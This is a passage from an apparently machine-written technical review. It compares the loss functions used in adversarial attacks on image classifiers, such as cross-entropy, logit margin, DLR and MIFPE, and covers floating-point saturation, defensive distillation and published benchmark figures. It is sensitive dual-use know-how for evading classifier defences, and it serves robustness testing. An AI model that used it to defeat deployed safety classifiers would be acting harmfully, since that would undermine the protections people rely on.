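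*Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (Yamamura, Sato and colleagues, 2022) replaces APGD's update with one that combines the current gradient with earlier search directions. With the logit margin as the loss in both attacks, the new attack succeeded more often than APGD on 63 of 64 defended models, and the highest-scoring wrong class changed more often during its searches. This fits the view that APGD tends to stay with an unpromising class. But the new attack also moves further between steps, so the extra class changes may be a by-product of a wider search rather than the reason it succeeds more often.

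The more evenly a loss spreads its push over the wrong classes, the more of them overtake the true class. Zhang and colleagues measured this by attacking a standard ImageNet ResNet-50 on 1,000 images with a generous budget of 16/255 and recording the true class's final rank among the 1,000 classes. They compared the logit margin, cross-entropy and their own loss, relative cross-entropy, which subtracts the average cross-entropy over all classes and so pushes every wrong class up equally. All three losses fooled the model on every image, but the true class's average final rank was 391 with the logit margin, 753 with cross-entropy and 1,000, the lowest possible, with relative cross-entropy. Pushing the true class further down helps an attacker who wants to keep the correct answer out of the model's top guesses, but it makes no difference to a tester who only counts errors. Relative cross-entropy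 was also slower than ordinary cross-entropy to fool the model in the early steps.

### Is the mixture the reason the probability margin works?

Xie and colleagues say that cross-entropy has trouble concentrating on one direction, while a targeted loss concentrates but neglects the alternatives. The probability margin combines the two and, they conclude, "thus is even more effective than the margin loss". This does not follow from the identities, because the logit margin combines the same two gradients. Any advantage must come from the unequal weights, and the one-pixel models show that no choice of weights is best for every network.

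The experiments support the claim more strongly than the algebra does. Under plain PGD, the probability margin found more errors than the logit margin on all 29 defended models, and the gap was widest on ImageNet, where many classes can share the probability. With sign steps, a difference in gradient direction is the natural explanation for this lead, although rounding could contribute. It remains uncertain whether the lead comes from the balance between spreading the push over several classes and committing to one.

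An ablation in their supplement bears on this. They replaced the loss with β·p_w − p_y and varied β from 0.5 to 1.5. In the terms used above, its gradient is

(p_y − βp_w) · ∇CE + βp_w · ∇(logit margin)

A smaller β therefore keeps the direction closer to cross-entropy, and for β below 1 some of the spreading remains even at a tie. With plain PGD on six models, β = 0.75 always gave the lowest or joint-lowest robust accuracy, but it beat β = 1 by at most 0.13 percentage points. Changing β across its whole range moved each model's robust accuracy by at most 0.56 points. On the three ImageNet models, even the worst β gave a stronger attack than the logit margin, while on the three CIFAR-10 models the worst β was slightly weaker than it. Mixing in some cross-entropy therefore seems to help on ImageNet, and the exact proportions hardly matter. This benefit does not require the loss to change sign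 where the model starts to err, since that happens only when β is 1.

Another result in the same paper is harder to reconcile with Xie and colleagues' explanation. They also ran PGD with MIFPE, a form of cross-entropy that rescales the logits to reduce rounding errors. MIFPE pushes every wrong class up and has no term that singles out the leading one, yet it found more errors than the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. An attack evidently does not need a mixture with the logit margin to do well. However, the rescaling changes the temperature, and therefore how strongly cross-entropy concentrates on the leading class, so MIFPE and the probability margin may both benefit from a push that is neither very even nor fixed on one class. By contrast, Gao and colleagues introduced their attack with a picture of the margin between probabilities but then used raw logits, because these found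 the most errors of the seven scalings they tried. They had fixed the wrong class in advance for each run, so there was no choice to make between spreading the push over several classes and committing to one.

Robust accuracy tests the explanation only indirectly. A direct test would record which wrong class each attack ended on and check whether the extra errors involve classes other than the highest-scoring wrong class at the start.

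### An early analysis of how far cross-entropy can push

In 2020, critics of cross-entropy usually said that it produced weak adversarial examples. In *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020) tried to explain this by dividing a targeted attack into three stages and following cross-entropy's gradient through them.

1. The model is at least 90% confident in some class other than the target. Cross-entropy's gradient is then close to that of a plain difference between two logits, raising the target and lowering the current favourite.
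2. No class reaches 90%. The gradient is a weighted sum of such differences, one for each rival of the target, and the weights sum to less than one.
3. The model is at least 90% confident in the target. The gradient approaches zero.

From the third stage they concluded that cross-entropy cannot raise the target's logit beyond a certain limit, whereas a loss on the logits can keep raising it. However, the theorem describes a limiting case. At 90% confidence the target's weight is still 0.1, and it reaches zero only as the confidence reaches 100%. In exact arithmetic, a sign step would stay the same size however small the gradient became, so for attacks that use the sign, the limit comes from rounding. Ozbulak and colleagues also explain that taking the sign does not remove the limit because once the largest gradient component falls below the computer's precision, its sign is zero too. *Theoretical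 Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) makes a similar division in its study of rounding, treating attacks before and after success separately.

The limit also applies only after the attack has succeeded, so it does not reduce the number of errors that a tester finds in a single model. It matters when the altered image is also meant to fool other models. For that use, *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) proposes continuing to increase the logit margin after cross-entropy has levelled off.

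Ozbulak and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 1,000 ImageNet images and scaled every step so that the total pixel change was the same for each loss. Cross-entropy took 55 steps on average to make the model predict the target class, while a margin between the target and its strongest rival took 95. When they kept only the sign of cross-entropy's gradient, the average rose to 116 steps, the slowest result in the test. Changing the step rule therefore affected the number of steps more than changing the loss did. They did not test the sign of the margin's gradient, so the results don't show which loss is faster for PGD.

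## Saturation, logit scale and rounding error

When a model is confident in the right answer, the gradient of cross-entropy is close to zero, because all its weights, including the −(1 − p_y) on the true class, approach zero as p_y approaches one. In exact arithmetic this should not affect a sign step, which ignores the size of the gradient. But computers keep only a limited number of digits, so on some confident models PGD with cross-entropy finds almost no errors, even with sign steps.

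### The running example at ten times the scale

Multiplying all of a model's logits by 10 does not change its predictions, because the ranking of the classes stays the same. In the running example, the logits become 30, 20, 18 and −10, and the true class's probability rises from 0.593 to 0.99995.

| | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy: weight on the true class | −0.407 | −0.0000515 |
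| Cross-entropy: second class's share of the upward push | 53.5% | 88.1% |
| Probability margin: weight on the true class | −0.371 | −0.0000969 |
| Probability margin: second class's share | 80.9% | 93.7% |
| Logit margin: weight on the true class | −1 | −1 |
| Logit margin: second class's share | 100% | 100% |

The direction of the cross-entropy gradient moves towards that of the logit margin, while its weights on the logits shrink by a factor of about 7,900. The pixel gradient shrinks by a factor of only 790, because the enlarged logits respond ten times as strongly to each pixel. With unlimited precision, only the change of direction would affect a sign step.

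### What 32-bit arithmetic does

A 32-bit floating-point number stores about seven significant digits and an exponent, so 0.0000515 keeps as many significant digits as 0.407. But subtracting p_y from 1 leaves few correct digits when the model is confident, because the digits of p_y are then nearly all nines.

To compute the softmax, software usually subtracts the largest logit from all of them and then sums the exponentials, so the leading class contributes exactly 1 to the sum. The 32-bit numbers just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart, and adding anything smaller than half that gap to 1 leaves it unchanged. If a single rival class accounts for most of the remaining probability, its contribution is lost once the true class's logit exceeds its own by about 16.6. The computed p_y is then exactly 1, and cross-entropy's weight on the true class is exactly 0. Rounding affects 1 − p_y before that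 point, with an error of at most about 0.1% at a lead of 10 but up to 20% at a lead of 15.

The weights on the wrong classes stay nonzero at much larger leads. At a lead of 20, the rival has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores accurately. The computed gradient therefore keeps the term that raises the rival's logit but loses the term that lowers the true class's. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the rival's logit by 1 and the true class's by 2. The attack should darken this pixel, because brightening it widens the true class's lead. But without the true class's weight, the computed gradient is positive, and the sign step brightens the pixel by the full amount.

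When the lead is large enough, the rival's exponential is too small for the number format and underflows to zero. All the weights are then zero, and the image stays where it started. *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) gives the threshold as a lead of 103.28 for 32-bit numbers, 16.64 for 16-bit and 744.44 for 64-bit. Underflow can also occur at a smaller lead, during backpropagation, if the network's own derivatives are small.

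Saturation also affects APGD's step size, because APGD uses the value of the loss as well as its gradient. Once p_y rounds to 1, cross-entropy stays at exactly 0 from one step to the next, so no step counts as an improvement and APGD halves its step size at every checkpoint. The logit margin avoids these problems because its weights on the logits are −1 and 1 however far ahead the true class is.

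Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, almost every component of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective, although it does not change the model's predictions. In the AutoAttack tests, the same model classified 81.30% of images correctly before any attack, 79.67% after APGD with cross-entropy, and 41.16% after APGD with the targeted DLR. Yu and Xu later plotted the gap between this model's two highest logits and found values in the thousands, far larger than needed to cause underflow.

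### The probability margin goes flat as well

The probability margin's weight on the true class is −p_y(1 − p_y + p_w). This is close to zero when the model is confidently right, because the bracketed term is close to zero, and when the model is confidently wrong, because p_y is close to zero. The loss is therefore flat on both sides of the decision boundary. Cross-entropy is flat only on the correct side, and its weight on the true class approaches −1 on the wrong side.

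An untargeted attack has already succeeded once the input is misclassified, so a flat loss can make it miss errors only where the input is still classified correctly. In that region, the probability margin is hardly better than cross-entropy. In the enlarged example, its weight on the true class is about twice as large, and that weight also becomes exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic when p_y rounds to 1.

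Yu and Xu came closest to testing this when they ran GAMA, the attack built on the probability margin, against the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Robust accuracy was 79.69% with GAMA, 79.12% with cross-entropy and 40.07% with the logit margin. An MNIST model from the same defence showed a similar pattern, with 99.29%, 99.28% and 94.68% respectively. GAMA has an extra term besides the margin, so these runs do not isolate the effect of the loss. But the results match what the formula predicts, and a tester who uses the probability margin on a very confident model should rescale the logits first.

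### Defensive distillation

The best-known defence to benefit from this problem was defensive distillation, which Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016. It uses two networks of the same size and a softmax that first divides the logits by a temperature T.

1. Train the first network, the teacher, at a high temperature.
2. Record the probabilities it gives each training image at that temperature.
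3. Train the second network to reproduce those probabilities, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and put the second network to use.

According to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), the last step makes the predictions more confident. It also hides the gradient, because the second network has learned logits that give moderate probabilities only after division by T. Without the division, the inputs to the softmax are T times larger. If the running example were the output at T = 100, the deployed network's logits would be 300, 200, 180 and −100. The true class would lead by 100, close to the point where 32-bit numbers underflow. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also uses T = 100 to illustrate why the computer can no longer find the gradient.

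Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in a short 2016 paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the logits by T again before computing the gradient, and found the distilled network no more secure than an ordinary one. They also explained that Papernot's own attack had failed because it worked directly on the logits and measured changes by their size there. Moving a logit at −100 barely affects the probabilities, while moving one from 10 to 0 can affect them greatly.

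*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists further attacks that defeated distillation, including the later attacks by Carlini and Wagner and one that trains a substitute model. The substitute attack doesn't need the distilled network's gradient, so its success is good evidence that the network's errors were already there.

### Other defences with unusual gradients

A large gap in success rate between two losses can also come from the attack's code. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences, including the detector from *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* by Yu, Hu and colleagues. The detector rejects an image if random noise changes the model's predictions too much, or if turning the image into an adversarial example takes too many gradient steps. In the original evaluation,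 with a budget of 0.1, PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with the logit margin.

Tramèr and colleagues normally see a difference of at most a few percentage points between cross-entropy and the logit margin, so a larger one led them to read the code. The code added the raw gradient to the image, without taking its sign or otherwise normalising it. The size of cross-entropy's gradient can be close to 1 when the top two classes are almost equally likely, and 10⁻⁵ or less when the model is confident. At 10⁻⁵, the attack needs about 100,000 steps to move as far as one step does when the gradient's size is 1. The size of the logit margin's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor of ten. This problem can occur without any rounding error, and restoring the sign step would remove the difference in step length. The developers said they had left the sign step out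 on purpose. The detector used the same code to count its own steps, and Tramèr and colleagues think it would probably have worked better with the sign.

Another of the thirteen defences, by Pang and colleagues, replaces cross-entropy during training with the distance between the network's features and a fixed centre for each class. The highest logit tended to be near 0 and the rest near −200, which reminded Tramèr and colleagues of distillation. But dividing the logits by a large constant only lowered the model's accuracy under attack from 24% to 18%. When they aimed at each wrong class's centre in turn, accuracy fell below 0.5%. The division may have helped so little because it restores the size of the gradient without choosing a target. If all the wrong classes have nearly the same logit, cross-entropy spreads its gradient evenly over them, whatever constant the logits are divided by.

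This is most likely the defence on which Croce and Hein found the large gap between cross-entropy and the logit margin. If so, saturation explains only part of that gap.

A third defence combines many small classifiers through an error-correcting code. The problem was a chain of operations that cancel mathematically. The implementation applied a sigmoid, took a logarithm, applied the softmax and took another logarithm for the loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked with the logit margin. Accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%, and to below 5% after they added restarts and a separate run for each wrong class.

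### The DLR: a loss with no scale

Croce and Hein designed the DLR so that, unlike cross-entropy and the logit margin, it does not depend on the scale of the logits:

DLR = (z_w − z_y) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z₁ and z₃ are the largest and third-largest logits. A constant added to every logit cancels within each difference, and a common factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. For a correctly classified image, the DLR lies between −1 and 0.

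For the targeted form, Croce and Hein change the denominator to the largest logit minus the average of the third- and fourth-largest. With the ordinary denominator, if the target ranked third, the numerator and denominator would differ only in sign, and the loss would stay at −1 however the attack changed the input.

An extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle hide the logit margin's gradient too. This is unlikely with sign steps, because multiplying the logits by a positive constant does not change the gradient's signs, and floating-point numbers can absorb a very large factor in the exponent. On the Atzmon model, whose logits are huge, Yu and Xu found more misclassifications with the logit margin (40.07% robust accuracy) than with the DLR (45.10%).

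The wider evidence comparing the logit margin with the DLR is mixed. Across Croce and Hein's 43 models, the logit margin was up to 21 percentage points worse than the DLR and never more than 5 points better, so they call the DLR more stable. Yu and Xu found the logit margin stronger on 39 of 40 models. Under sign steps, any advantage of the DLR must come mainly from its push on the third class, which changes the direction, and not from the invariance Croce and Hein designed it for.

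### Jitter, and models that are not confident enough

*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab et al., 2021) studied 19 defended CIFAR-10 models and found that attacks were also weak when the logits were very small. Two of the models had logits close to zero and never predicted a class with a probability above 0.51. The softmax does not saturate on such models, but small logits act like a high temperature, so the cross-entropy gradient weights the wrong classes almost equally.

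Their loss, Jitter, first rescales the logits by the largest absolute value among them:

ẑ = softmax(α · z / max|zᵢ|), with α = 10

Jitter then adds random noise to ẑ and measures the straight-line distance from the result to the vector that has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The noise is meant to make the attack try more wrong classes. Once the model misclassifies the image, Jitter divides this distance by the size of the perturbation, so that the attack looks for a smaller perturbation.

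The rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying every logit by a constant, but not of adding a constant to every logit. The running example's logits become 10, 6.67, 6 and −3.33, so the true class leads by 3.33. If the model added 100 to every logit before rescaling, its predictions would stay the same, but the rescaled lead would be about 0.1.

On one of the two models with low confidence, by Jin and Rinard, Schwinn and colleagues added the parts of Jitter one at a time to an APGD attack:

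| Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 52.34% |
| Cross-entropy on rescaled logits | 18.29% |
| Distance on rescaled logits | 18.13% |
| Distance on rescaled logits, with noise | 7.54% |

Most of the gain came from the rescaling. Spreading the push too evenly across classes can't be the whole explanation, since the logit margin puts all its push on one class and still left 47.78% robust accuracy. The DLR loss, which rescales that margin, left 21.33%.

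Jitter gave the lowest robust accuracy on all 19 models. Excluding Jin and Rinard's model, its lead over the next-best loss ranged from 0.03 to about 2.3 percentage points. Part of this lead may be due to tuning, because Schwinn and colleagues chose Jitter's noise level separately for each model from five values, while the other losses have nothing to tune.

### MIFPE

Yu and Xu kept cross-entropy and changed only the scale of the logits. Their loss, MIFPE (short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors"), is

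MIFPE = CE(T · z / Δ), with Δ = z₁ − z₂ and T = 1

Here Δ is the gap between the two highest logits. The attack recomputes Δ at every step but treats it as a constant when taking the gradient, so the division adds no extra term to the gradient. If the DLR also treated its denominator as a constant, its sign step would be identical to the logit margin's. After the division, the top logit always leads the second by exactly 1, so the top class's probability can never exceed 0.731, which prevents saturation. In the running example Δ is 1, so MIFPE equals cross-entropy. If the logits are ten times larger, MIFPE divides them by 10 and gives the same loss.

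Yu and Xu compared the losses on 40 defended models, using PGD with 100 steps, momentum and a shrinking step size. MIFPE gave a lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, the logit margin, the DLR and GAMA on every one. The logit margin beat cross-entropy on 26 of the 40. Some of the results, as robust accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR | GAMA | MIFPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
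| Atzmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 79.69 | 40.06 |
| Hypersphere embedding, CIFAR-10 | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 54.37 | 53.85 |
| TRADES, CIFAR-10 | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.38 | 53.22 |
| Robustness library, CIFAR-10 | 51.56 | 52.07 | 52.81 | 50.04 | 49.84 |
| Robustness library ResNet-50, ImageNet | 32.16 | 32.24 | 32.80 | 29.72 | 29.60 |

The advantage remains without the momentum or the shrinking step. In that setting, robust accuracy on the TRADES model was 55.46% with cross-entropy, 54.23% with the logit margin, 54.39% with the DLR and 53.42% with MIFPE.

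### Is rounding really the cause?

Yu and Xu attribute these gains to smaller rounding errors. That explanation is convincing for the Atzmon model, but Yu and Xu's own measurements are the best reason to doubt it for the more typical models.

On the TRADES model the gap between the top two logits did not exceed 10, and on the hypersphere model it stayed below 1. With gaps this small, the rounding error in cross-entropy's weights is tiny. Yet MIFPE lowered robust accuracy by 1.99 percentage points on the first model and 7.58 on the second. When Yu and Xu repeated the attack on the TRADES model in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic, the result of plain PGD hardly changed. If rounding error were weakening cross-entropy, the 64-bit attack should have been stronger, because 64-bit numbers have about nine more significant digits than 32-bit ones. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not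 a practical remedy, but the simpler conclusion is that rounding error was not a problem on this model.

Yu and Xu also tracked images on which cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded. Under cross-entropy, the true class's lead dropped quickly to near zero and then stayed just above it, while under MIFPE it kept falling and turned negative. Yu and Xu suggest that rounding errors grow as an image nears the decision boundary. They base this on the error curve for a single image as they vary the factor that scales its logits. A very small factor does shrink the gradient, but plain cross-entropy has a fixed factor of 1. Its weight on the true class grows as the lead falls and reaches at least 1/2 at a tie, so rounding should harm it least at the boundary.

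The change of direction is a better explanation. Suppose the second class is almost level with the correct one, and the logits are 3, 2.9, 1.8 and −1. Cross-entropy gives the second class 74% of the upward push, and the rest goes to classes that are well behind. MIFPE multiplies the logits by 10 here and gives the second class more than 99.99%. Far from the boundary, with logits of 10, 2, 1.8 and −1, the three wrong classes receive 54%, 44% and 3% of the push from cross-entropy but 38%, 37% and 26% from MIFPE. So MIFPE spreads the push across the wrong classes early in the attack and concentrates it on one at the end. This may be why it does so well in Xie and colleagues' tests without any term for the leading wrong class. The probability margin also concentrates the push as a tie approaches, though less abruptly.

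Yu and Xu also argue that the logit margin and the DLR lose strength by ignoring most of the logits, but the experiment behind this claim can't separate the effect of the number of logits from that of temperature. They used underflow to limit how many logits could influence the gradient, and found that the attack grew stronger as more took part. But they controlled the number by changing the scale, which also changed the temperature.

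### T-MIFPE and its optimal scale

Yu and Xu had chosen T = 1 by experiment. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025), they and three colleagues looked for a theoretical value of T and called the resulting loss T-MIFPE.

The derivation starts from the part of the gradient that closes the gap between the top two classes. With the logits multiplied by c = t/Δ, this part is c(1 − p₁) times the gradient of z₂ − z₁, where p₁ is the top class's probability after rescaling. If rounding adds an error of at most ε, the relative error is at most

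ε / |c(1 − p₁) · ∇(z₂ − z₁)|

Only c(1 − p₁) depends on the scale, so the best t is the one that makes it largest. A small t makes c small, and a large t drives 1 − p₁ towards zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B is the sum of e^(c(zⱼ − z₁)) over all classes and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by zⱼ − z₁. Since B and S themselves depend on t, this is an equation to solve numerically and not a formula for t*. It can have more than one solution when two logits are close together and many others lie far behind.

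The optimal value t* is about 1.28 for two classes and about 1.32 for the running example. In that example, c(1 − p₁) is 0.427 at t = 1.32, compared with 0.407 at t = 1, so the original choice was already close to the optimum.

What the attacker wants from the gradient changes once the attack succeeds, and it also differs between untargeted and targeted attacks. The paper therefore derives a scale for each of four phases:

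| Phase | Quantity to maximise | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, no error yet | c(1 − p₁) | t* from the equation above |
| Untargeted, error found | c · p₁ | the larger of 1 and λΔ/(z₁ − z_y) |
| Targeted, target not yet on top | c(p₁ − p_target) | the larger of 1 and λΔ/(z₁ − z_target) |
| Targeted, target on top | c(1 − p₁) | t* from the equation above |

In the second and third phases the quantity keeps growing with t until it is limited by underflow, so λ is the underflow threshold (about 103 for 32-bit numbers). Unless the top two logits are nearly tied, cross-entropy at this scale puts practically all its weight on two classes, the top one and either the true class or the target. Its gradient then has practically the same direction as that of the logit margin, the loss that MIFPE was supposed to improve on.

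The error model is also questionable because it treats ε as a fixed amount, 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers, while floating-point rounding error is mostly proportional to the number being rounded. A fixed amount suits the subtraction 1 − p_y but not the small probabilities of the wrong classes, which keep their relative accuracy until they underflow.

Yu, Xu and colleagues tested T-MIFPE in untargeted attacks on 30 models, again with 100 steps of PGD. Robust accuracy was lower with T-MIFPE than with the DLR on all 30 models, with cross-entropy on 29, with the logit margin on 29, and with GAMA on 26. They did not test targeted attacks, and the second phase cannot add errors to an untargeted test that keeps the errors it has found. The experiments therefore bear only on the first row of the table.

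T-MIFPE was better than MIFPE on 22 models, equal on six and worse on two, both of them ImageNet models. Its largest gain was 0.19 percentage points. The two papers used different schedules for shrinking the step, and MIFPE's score on the Robustness library's ImageNet model was 29.60% in the first paper and 30.06% in the second, a difference more than twice the largest gain from the optimal scale. The scores for cross-entropy, the logit margin, the DLR and GAMA are the same to two decimal places for the models that both papers share, which suggests that the second paper reused them instead of rerunning those attacks with the new schedule.

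## Measured results with the loss as the only difference

To compare losses fairly, a tester has to attack the same model on the same images with the same budget, number of steps and update rule, and change only the function whose gradient the attack follows. Sriramanan and colleagues did this in 2020 while working out which parts of GAMA mattered. They ran PGD on a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES on CIFAR-10. The budget was 0.031 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, just under 8/255. Robust accuracy, in per cent, was:

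| Loss | 100 steps, one run | 100 steps, five runs | 10 steps, one run | 10 steps, five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 55.61 | 55.27 | 56.70 | 56.31 |
| Logit margin | 54.19 | 54.07 | 55.04 | 54.75 |
| Probability margin | 53.94 | 53.80 | 54.87 | 54.68 |

In a single 100-step run, switching from cross-entropy to the logit margin lowered robust accuracy by 1.42 points. Switching from the logit margin to the probability margin lowered it by another 0.25 points, or 25 of the 10,000 test images.

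One ten-step run with the logit margin found more errors than five 100-step runs with cross-entropy, which took fifty times as many steps. The probability margin's lead over the logit margin is much smaller than the logit margin's lead over cross-entropy, and it shrank to 0.07 points in five ten-step runs. Still, one 100-step run with the probability margin found more errors than five such runs with the logit margin.

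### Twenty-nine leaderboard models

Xie and colleagues compared the losses on many more models. They tested the top ten CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench, the top eight for CIFAR-100 (a similar set of small photographs in a hundred classes) and the top eleven for ImageNet. The budget was 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. They ran 100 steps of both PGD and APGD with each of four losses.

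The probability margin gave the lowest robust accuracy of the four on every model, with both PGD and APGD. Some of the PGD results, in per cent:

| Model | Before attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25 | 73.60 | 71.61 | 71.56 | 71.34 |
| CIFAR-10, another WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74 | 68.63 | 68.49 | 67.83 | 67.08 |
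| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 70.77 | 38.98 | 37.20 | 36.72 | 36.03 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 78.18 | 59.47 | 59.80 | 59.31 | 57.97 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 77.48 | 58.42 | 59.17 | 58.63 | 57.24 |
| ImageNet, RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.45 | 51.02 | 51.65 | 51.22 | 49.67 |
| ImageNet, "Mixing" | 81.10 | 67.55 | 61.05 | 59.79 | 59.20 |

XCiT and Swin are transformers, the WideResNets and ConvNeXt are convolutional networks, and the "Mixing" model blends a robust classifier with a more accurate one.

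With PGD, the probability margin led the logit margin by an average of 0.33 points on CIFAR-10, 0.47 on CIFAR-100 and 1.35 on ImageNet. Its average lead over the best of the other three losses on each ImageNet model was 1.31 points with PGD and 1.22 with APGD, though the paper quotes only the 1.22.

These averages come from the accuracy columns, because some of the differences printed beside them are wrong. The printed difference is 0.12 for one CIFAR-100 WideResNet and 0.31 for XCiT-L12, but the accuracies differ by 0.88 and 0.69. One of the accuracies also looks like a misprint. On a CIFAR-10 model labelled WRN-A4, the logit margin's robust accuracy is 67.87% with PGD and 66.82% with APGD, while for every other loss on that model the two attacks give accuracies within 0.13 points of each other. If the PGD figure should be 66.87%, the average lead on CIFAR-10 falls to 0.23 points, close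 to the 0.25 that Sriramanan and colleagues measured on their one model.

The choice of loss mattered more than the choice between PGD and APGD. On ImageNet, switching from PGD to APGD lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.41 points with cross-entropy and at most 0.12 points with the probability margin.

The lead grows with the number of classes, as expected if it comes from pushing on more than one wrong class. But the ImageNet tests also had half the budget, and most of the ImageNet models have different architectures from the CIFAR ones. Architecture is probably not the main reason, since two networks with the same RaWideResNet design show leads of 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.55 on ImageNet. Training also matters. The lead ranges from 0.10 to 0.75 points among four CIFAR-10 models with the same WideResNet-70-16 architecture.

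### Where cross-entropy keeps up with the logit margin

On all 18 CIFAR models, attacks with the logit margin found more errors than attacks with cross-entropy, by an average of about two points on CIFAR-10 and three on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet the two losses were nearly level, with the logit margin ahead by an average of 0.36 points when the "Mixing" model is excluded. Cross-entropy beat the logit margin on three of the eleven ImageNet models with PGD and on six with APGD. It also beat the DLR on eight with PGD.

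*SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split. It compares a new attack with others, including PGD on cross-entropy and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack kept within the budget in the same way as PGD. These two attacks may therefore differ in their update rule as well as their loss. With 100 steps and a budget of 8/255, cross-entropy caused more errors on five of six ImageNet models. On ConvNeXt-L, for example, 67.78% of images were misclassified after the cross-entropy attack and 64.04% after the Carlini–Wagner attack. With the same budget and 500 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack caused more errors on 23 of 24 models across three smaller datasets.

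Those 24 models also show how much the gap between the attacks depends on the defender's training. Liu and colleagues trained the same ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 in four ways. With ordinary adversarial training, the cross-entropy attack was ahead by 0.27 points. With three later methods (MART, HAT and LOAT), the Carlini–Wagner attack was ahead by 5.23, 3.72 and 4.18 points. Testing only the first model would have suggested that the two attacks were equally good.

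*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* includes older and weaker defences than the leaderboard's top models. Cross-entropy beat the logit margin by 0.09 to 0.24 points on all five of its MNIST models. On its 15 CIFAR-10 models where the attack could change each pixel only by a limited amount, cross-entropy won on three, all with a robust accuracy below 48% under that attack. The top models that Xie and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 all have a robust accuracy above 64% under every loss, so the results from Xie and colleagues may exaggerate how often the logit margin wins on ordinary models.

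The true robust accuracy is unknown in most of these comparisons, but *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026) describes a case where it was obvious in advance. The researchers ran APGD with cross-entropy and a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value and so replace the whole image. Robust accuracy should therefore fall to 0%, but on one network it did not, even after extensive tuning. The researchers then switched to what they call a modified DLR, but the formula they give has no denominator and is the logit margin. The classifier may have only two classes, which would explain why they dropped the third logit. If so, APGD would follow the same path with cross-entropy as with the logit margin in exact arithmetic, and rounding probably caused the failure.

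### The losses miss different images

Two attacks with nearly equal totals can still find different errors. Liu and colleagues recorded which CIFAR-10 images each attack fooled on the ResNet-34 with ordinary adversarial training:

- Both attacks fooled the model on 54.71% of images.
- Only the cross-entropy attack fooled it on 1.84%.
- Only the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled it on 1.57%.

The totals differ by 0.27 points, but the attacks disagree on 3.41% of images. Running both would find more errors than either one alone.

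The errors that cross-entropy missed bear on how often, in a real network, a correctly classified image has a higher cross-entropy than a misclassified one, a question the theory of misranking left open. Liu and colleagues show one such pair, two altered versions of the same CIFAR-10 picture within the same budget. PGD on cross-entropy produced a version with a loss of 1.196, which the model still classified correctly. The Carlini–Wagner attack produced a version with a loss of 1.057, which the model misclassified.

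They then looked for more cases on a ResNet-18. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded where PGD failed on 190 images, or 1.9% of the test set. On these images, the cross-entropy of PGD's failed attempts was on average 0.105 higher than that of the successful Carlini–Wagner attacks. So on average PGD raised the loss further than the successful attack did, but in a direction that did not lead to an error. The results were similar on a GoogLeNet (192 images) and a VGG-19 (202 images). An average cannot show that every failure was of this kind, but these results suggest that misranking lowers the attack's success rate by something like one or two percentage points on models like these.

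The logit margin never ranks a correct output above a wrong one, so each error missed with the logit margin was a failure of the search. More restarts or a better search could in principle find all of these errors, but might not find all the errors missed with cross-entropy.

The two attacks disagreed on 341 of the 10,000 images (3.41%). If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either one, the attacks' totals would typically differ by about 18 images. The actual difference was 27, so the cross-entropy attack's lead on this model could easily be chance.

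Xie and colleagues report only totals, so the same calculation isn't possible for their models. Their typical CIFAR-10 gap between the two margins is about 20 images. That gap would be strong evidence if the probability margin found every error that the logit margin found and 20 more, but weak evidence if each found errors that the other missed, 110 for the probability margin and 90 for the logit margin. The probability margin did better on all ten CIFAR-10 models, which makes chance a much less likely explanation, although the ten results aren't independent because the models share their test images and much of their training.

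The 1.35-point gap on ImageNet is too large to be explained by chance. The printed accuracies are consistent with a test on the full validation set of 50,000 images, but not on the 5,000 that RobustBench uses. Even with only 10,000 images, the gap would be 135 images. If the attacks disagreed on 5% of those 10,000, chance would typically produce a difference of about 22 images.

### Rescaled cross-entropy does better still

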